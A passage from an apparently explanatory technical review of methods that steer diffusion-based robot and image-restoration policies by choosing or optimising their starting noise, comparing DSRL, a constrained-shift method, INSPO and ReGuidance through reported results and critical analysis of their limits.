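2. A second learns the value of a starting noise. It draws ordinary noise, runs the policy and copies the first network's value for the resulting action.
3. The steering network learns to choose noise with a high value.

Step 2 can assign values to noises the robot has never tried, because many different noises lead to nearly the same action. The method also needs no access to the policy's weights.

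DSRL raised a real robot arm's success rate at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 after about 40 practice attempts. A standard reinforcement learning method given the same demonstrations never succeeded. DSRL also raised the success rate of π0, a large general-purpose robot policy, at switching on a toaster from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20.

In a set of ten simulated tasks learned entirely from recorded data, the base policy's success rate rounded to zero on nine. DSRL achieved some success on seven of the nine, including 88% on one and 53% on another, but stayed at zero on the other two, where methods that trained a new policy reached up to 27% and 16%. Steering can therefore work even when the base policy's success rate is near zero. As in the earlier example of ten chunks in a row, a policy may rarely complete a sequence even though each action in it is fairly likely. Wagenmaker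 and colleagues expect steering to work as long as the base policy shows some behaviour that helps solve the task. *LoRN* (2026), which restricts the steering to a small set of noise patterns, also acknowledges that steering cannot directly teach a frozen policy a missing skill.

A single action that is very rare is harder to reach. In the two-mode example, only the top 0.1% of starting noises lead to the rare mode. DSRL's second value network trains on ordinary noise, so only one draw in a thousand lands in that region. If the value is flat elsewhere, the search has no direction to follow and has to find the first example by chance, just like ordinary sampling.

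Choosing the starting noise is harder in practice for large action chunks, where the noise has many entries (1,600 for π0). *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to such action spaces, and that the usual workaround is to repeat one noise pattern throughout the chunk, which ordinary noise would never do. The paper proposes using a single well-chosen noise vector in every situation. This is much simpler, but with a deterministic sampler it removes all variety, leaving one action per situation. *From Noise to Control* (2026) adds that optimising the noise is often ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change to the noise in one direction may alter the behaviour greatly, while a similar change in another direction hardly affects it.

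### How far the noise may move

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that, by construction, any starting noise leads to an action like those in the training data. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, found that this fails when the noise itself becomes unusual. On a simulated running task, DSRL chose larger and larger noise vectors, and performance fell as they grew. They instead start from ordinary noise ε and learn a shift Δ that depends on the situation and on ε:

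w = ε + Δ, with the average of |Δ|² at most δ.

During training, a penalty on the shift Δ rises when the average of |Δ|² exceeds δ and falls when it is below δ. For small, smooth shifts, the KL divergence between the new noise and ordinary noise is about half that average, so δ sets a limit of roughly δ/2 nats per action chunk. The KL divergence between the resulting actions and the base policy's actions cannot exceed the divergence between the two noise distributions.

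Their test had four goals with equal rewards, all of which the base policy reached. DSRL collapsed to one goal immediately. The constrained method kept several goals with δ = 0.01 or 0.05 but also collapsed to one with δ = 0.1. Always choosing one of four equal goals requires a change of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The budget is only 0.05 nats per chunk, but it applies to each chunk separately, so about 28 chunks would be enough. Either small preferences added up along the path, or the approximation understated the change.

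The same budget also limits how likely rare actions can become. Simsir and Oguz use δ = 0.35 in most experiments, or about 0.175 nats per chunk. If the method uses this budget evenly across situations, it can raise an action's probability from 0.1% to at most about 6%. A budget large enough to make that action common would also let the policy abandon its other behaviours when their reward is equal. The tight budget works well for improving skills the robot already has. On a physical arm, it raised the number of successful attempts to pick up and place a cube from 18 to 33 out of 40.

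### Searching for noise while the robot moves

DSRL needs practice attempts, which don't help when an obstacle first appears while the robot is working. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) instead search for a suitable noise at each decision. Their policies turn noise into an action chunk in a single network evaluation. This leaves no intermediate steps to guide, but makes it quick to differentiate the action with respect to the noise.

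Their method, INSPO, improves a batch of noise vectors by gradient descent on the predicted constraint violations plus the penalty

(|w|²/d − 1)²,

where d is the number of entries in w. The penalty keeps the noise close to its usual length. Among the vectors whose next actions satisfy every constraint, INSPO picks the one that has moved least. It carries the best half of the batch over to the next decision and replaces the rest with fresh noise.

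In one test, a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target while avoiding two new obstacles. The score measures how well the block covers the target, and any attempt with a collision scores zero. For guided diffusion, the table shows the best result from three guidance scales.

| Method | Score | Attempts with a collision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, no steering | 15.1 | 76% | 0.01 |
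| Best of 32 samples | 28.8 | 54% | 0.01 |
| Editing the action directly | 46.6 | 28% | 0.01 |
| Guided diffusion, 10 steps | 64.3 | 6% | 0.09 |
| Guided diffusion, 100 steps | 65.7 | 2% | 0.89 |
| INSPO, batch of 32 | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 |

The difference in speed is clear, but the small lead in score over guided diffusion is uncertain because the test had only 50 scenarios. Direct editing moved the robot out of the obstacles' way but lost the delicate contact that pushing requires. INSPO kept that contact because every candidate still came from the trained policy. In a test on a real robot arm, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 for best-of-32 selection and 2 without steering.

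The length penalty is a weak safeguard, as the earlier example of a vector of ones showed. INSPO's tendency to make small moves is probably a better one, but it also keeps the search close to its random starting points, most of which lead to common behaviours. Gradient descent works here because avoiding an obstacle usually requires only a modest detour, and the constraint's gradient leads to it. There is no such gradient towards a detour that belongs to a distant rare mode. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that INSPO cannot produce behaviour far outside the training distribution and that the robot needs a fail-safe for when no available action satisfies the constraints.

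*Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) keeps the learned starting noise and adds a second learned control over the network's internal representations of the action. This may widen the range to include actions that no starting noise would produce, but it no longer guarantees that the original policy could have generated each output.

### Starting again from a candidate

When a user already has a promising sample, ReGuidance (Karan et al.) recovers its starting noise, so there is no need to search for it. The method runs the deterministic base sampler backwards from the sample to pure noise, then forwards again from that noise with guidance. Without guidance, an exact forward run would return the same sample, so any improvement has to come from combining guidance with a better starting point than random noise.

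Karan and colleagues tested this on photographs with a large square missing, using candidates from three existing restoration methods. The first measure in the table compares each result with the original photograph, and the second, CMMD, compares the generated images as a group with real ones. Lower values are better for both.

| Source of the candidate | Distance to original, before → after | CMMD, before → after |
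|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 0.418 → 0.376 | 1.103 → 0.628 |
| DDRM | 0.426 → 0.372 | 1.164 → 0.616 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 0.393 → 0.386 | 0.720 → 1.107 |

Realism improved greatly for two sources and worsened for the third. Reference runs that started from the original photographs produced a distance of 0.290 but a CMMD of 0.942, less realistic than the results from the DAPS and DDRM candidates. The photographs were already realistic, so the flaws must have come from the guided run or from errors in recovering the noise. ReGuidance can therefore make a valid candidate worse.

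Good starting noises seem to lie in separate regions. The noises recovered from different candidates for the same photograph were far apart. Slightly disturbing any of them still gave a realistic picture, but averaging two often caused visible defects. Karan and colleagues take this as a sign that the good regions are disconnected. However, at the distances they report, averaging two noises of ordinary length also makes the result 13% to 29% shorter, which could cause defects by itself.

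These separate regions help with rare behaviour. In the two-mode example, running the sampler backwards from a rare sample gives a starting noise in the top 0.1%, and running it forwards from there returns to the rare mode unless the guidance pushes the sample out. ReGuidance can therefore preserve a rare mode that random starting noise would almost always miss, but it needs a candidate already in that mode, such as a single recorded example or a sample found by a low-density search.

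Karan and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of the method on a distribution with two equal Gaussian modes. They prove that a candidate moves closer to the centre of the right mode if it already satisfies the measurement and lies close enough to that mode. They describe this as a gain in realism, but it also reduces variety.

The protection depends on a deterministic sampler. When Karan and colleagues added fresh noise at each step, the distance between DAPS candidates and the original rose to 0.470, higher than before ReGuidance. Fresh noise removes the sample's dependence on its starting point, so a rare candidate would be little more likely to return to its mode than a sample started from random noise.
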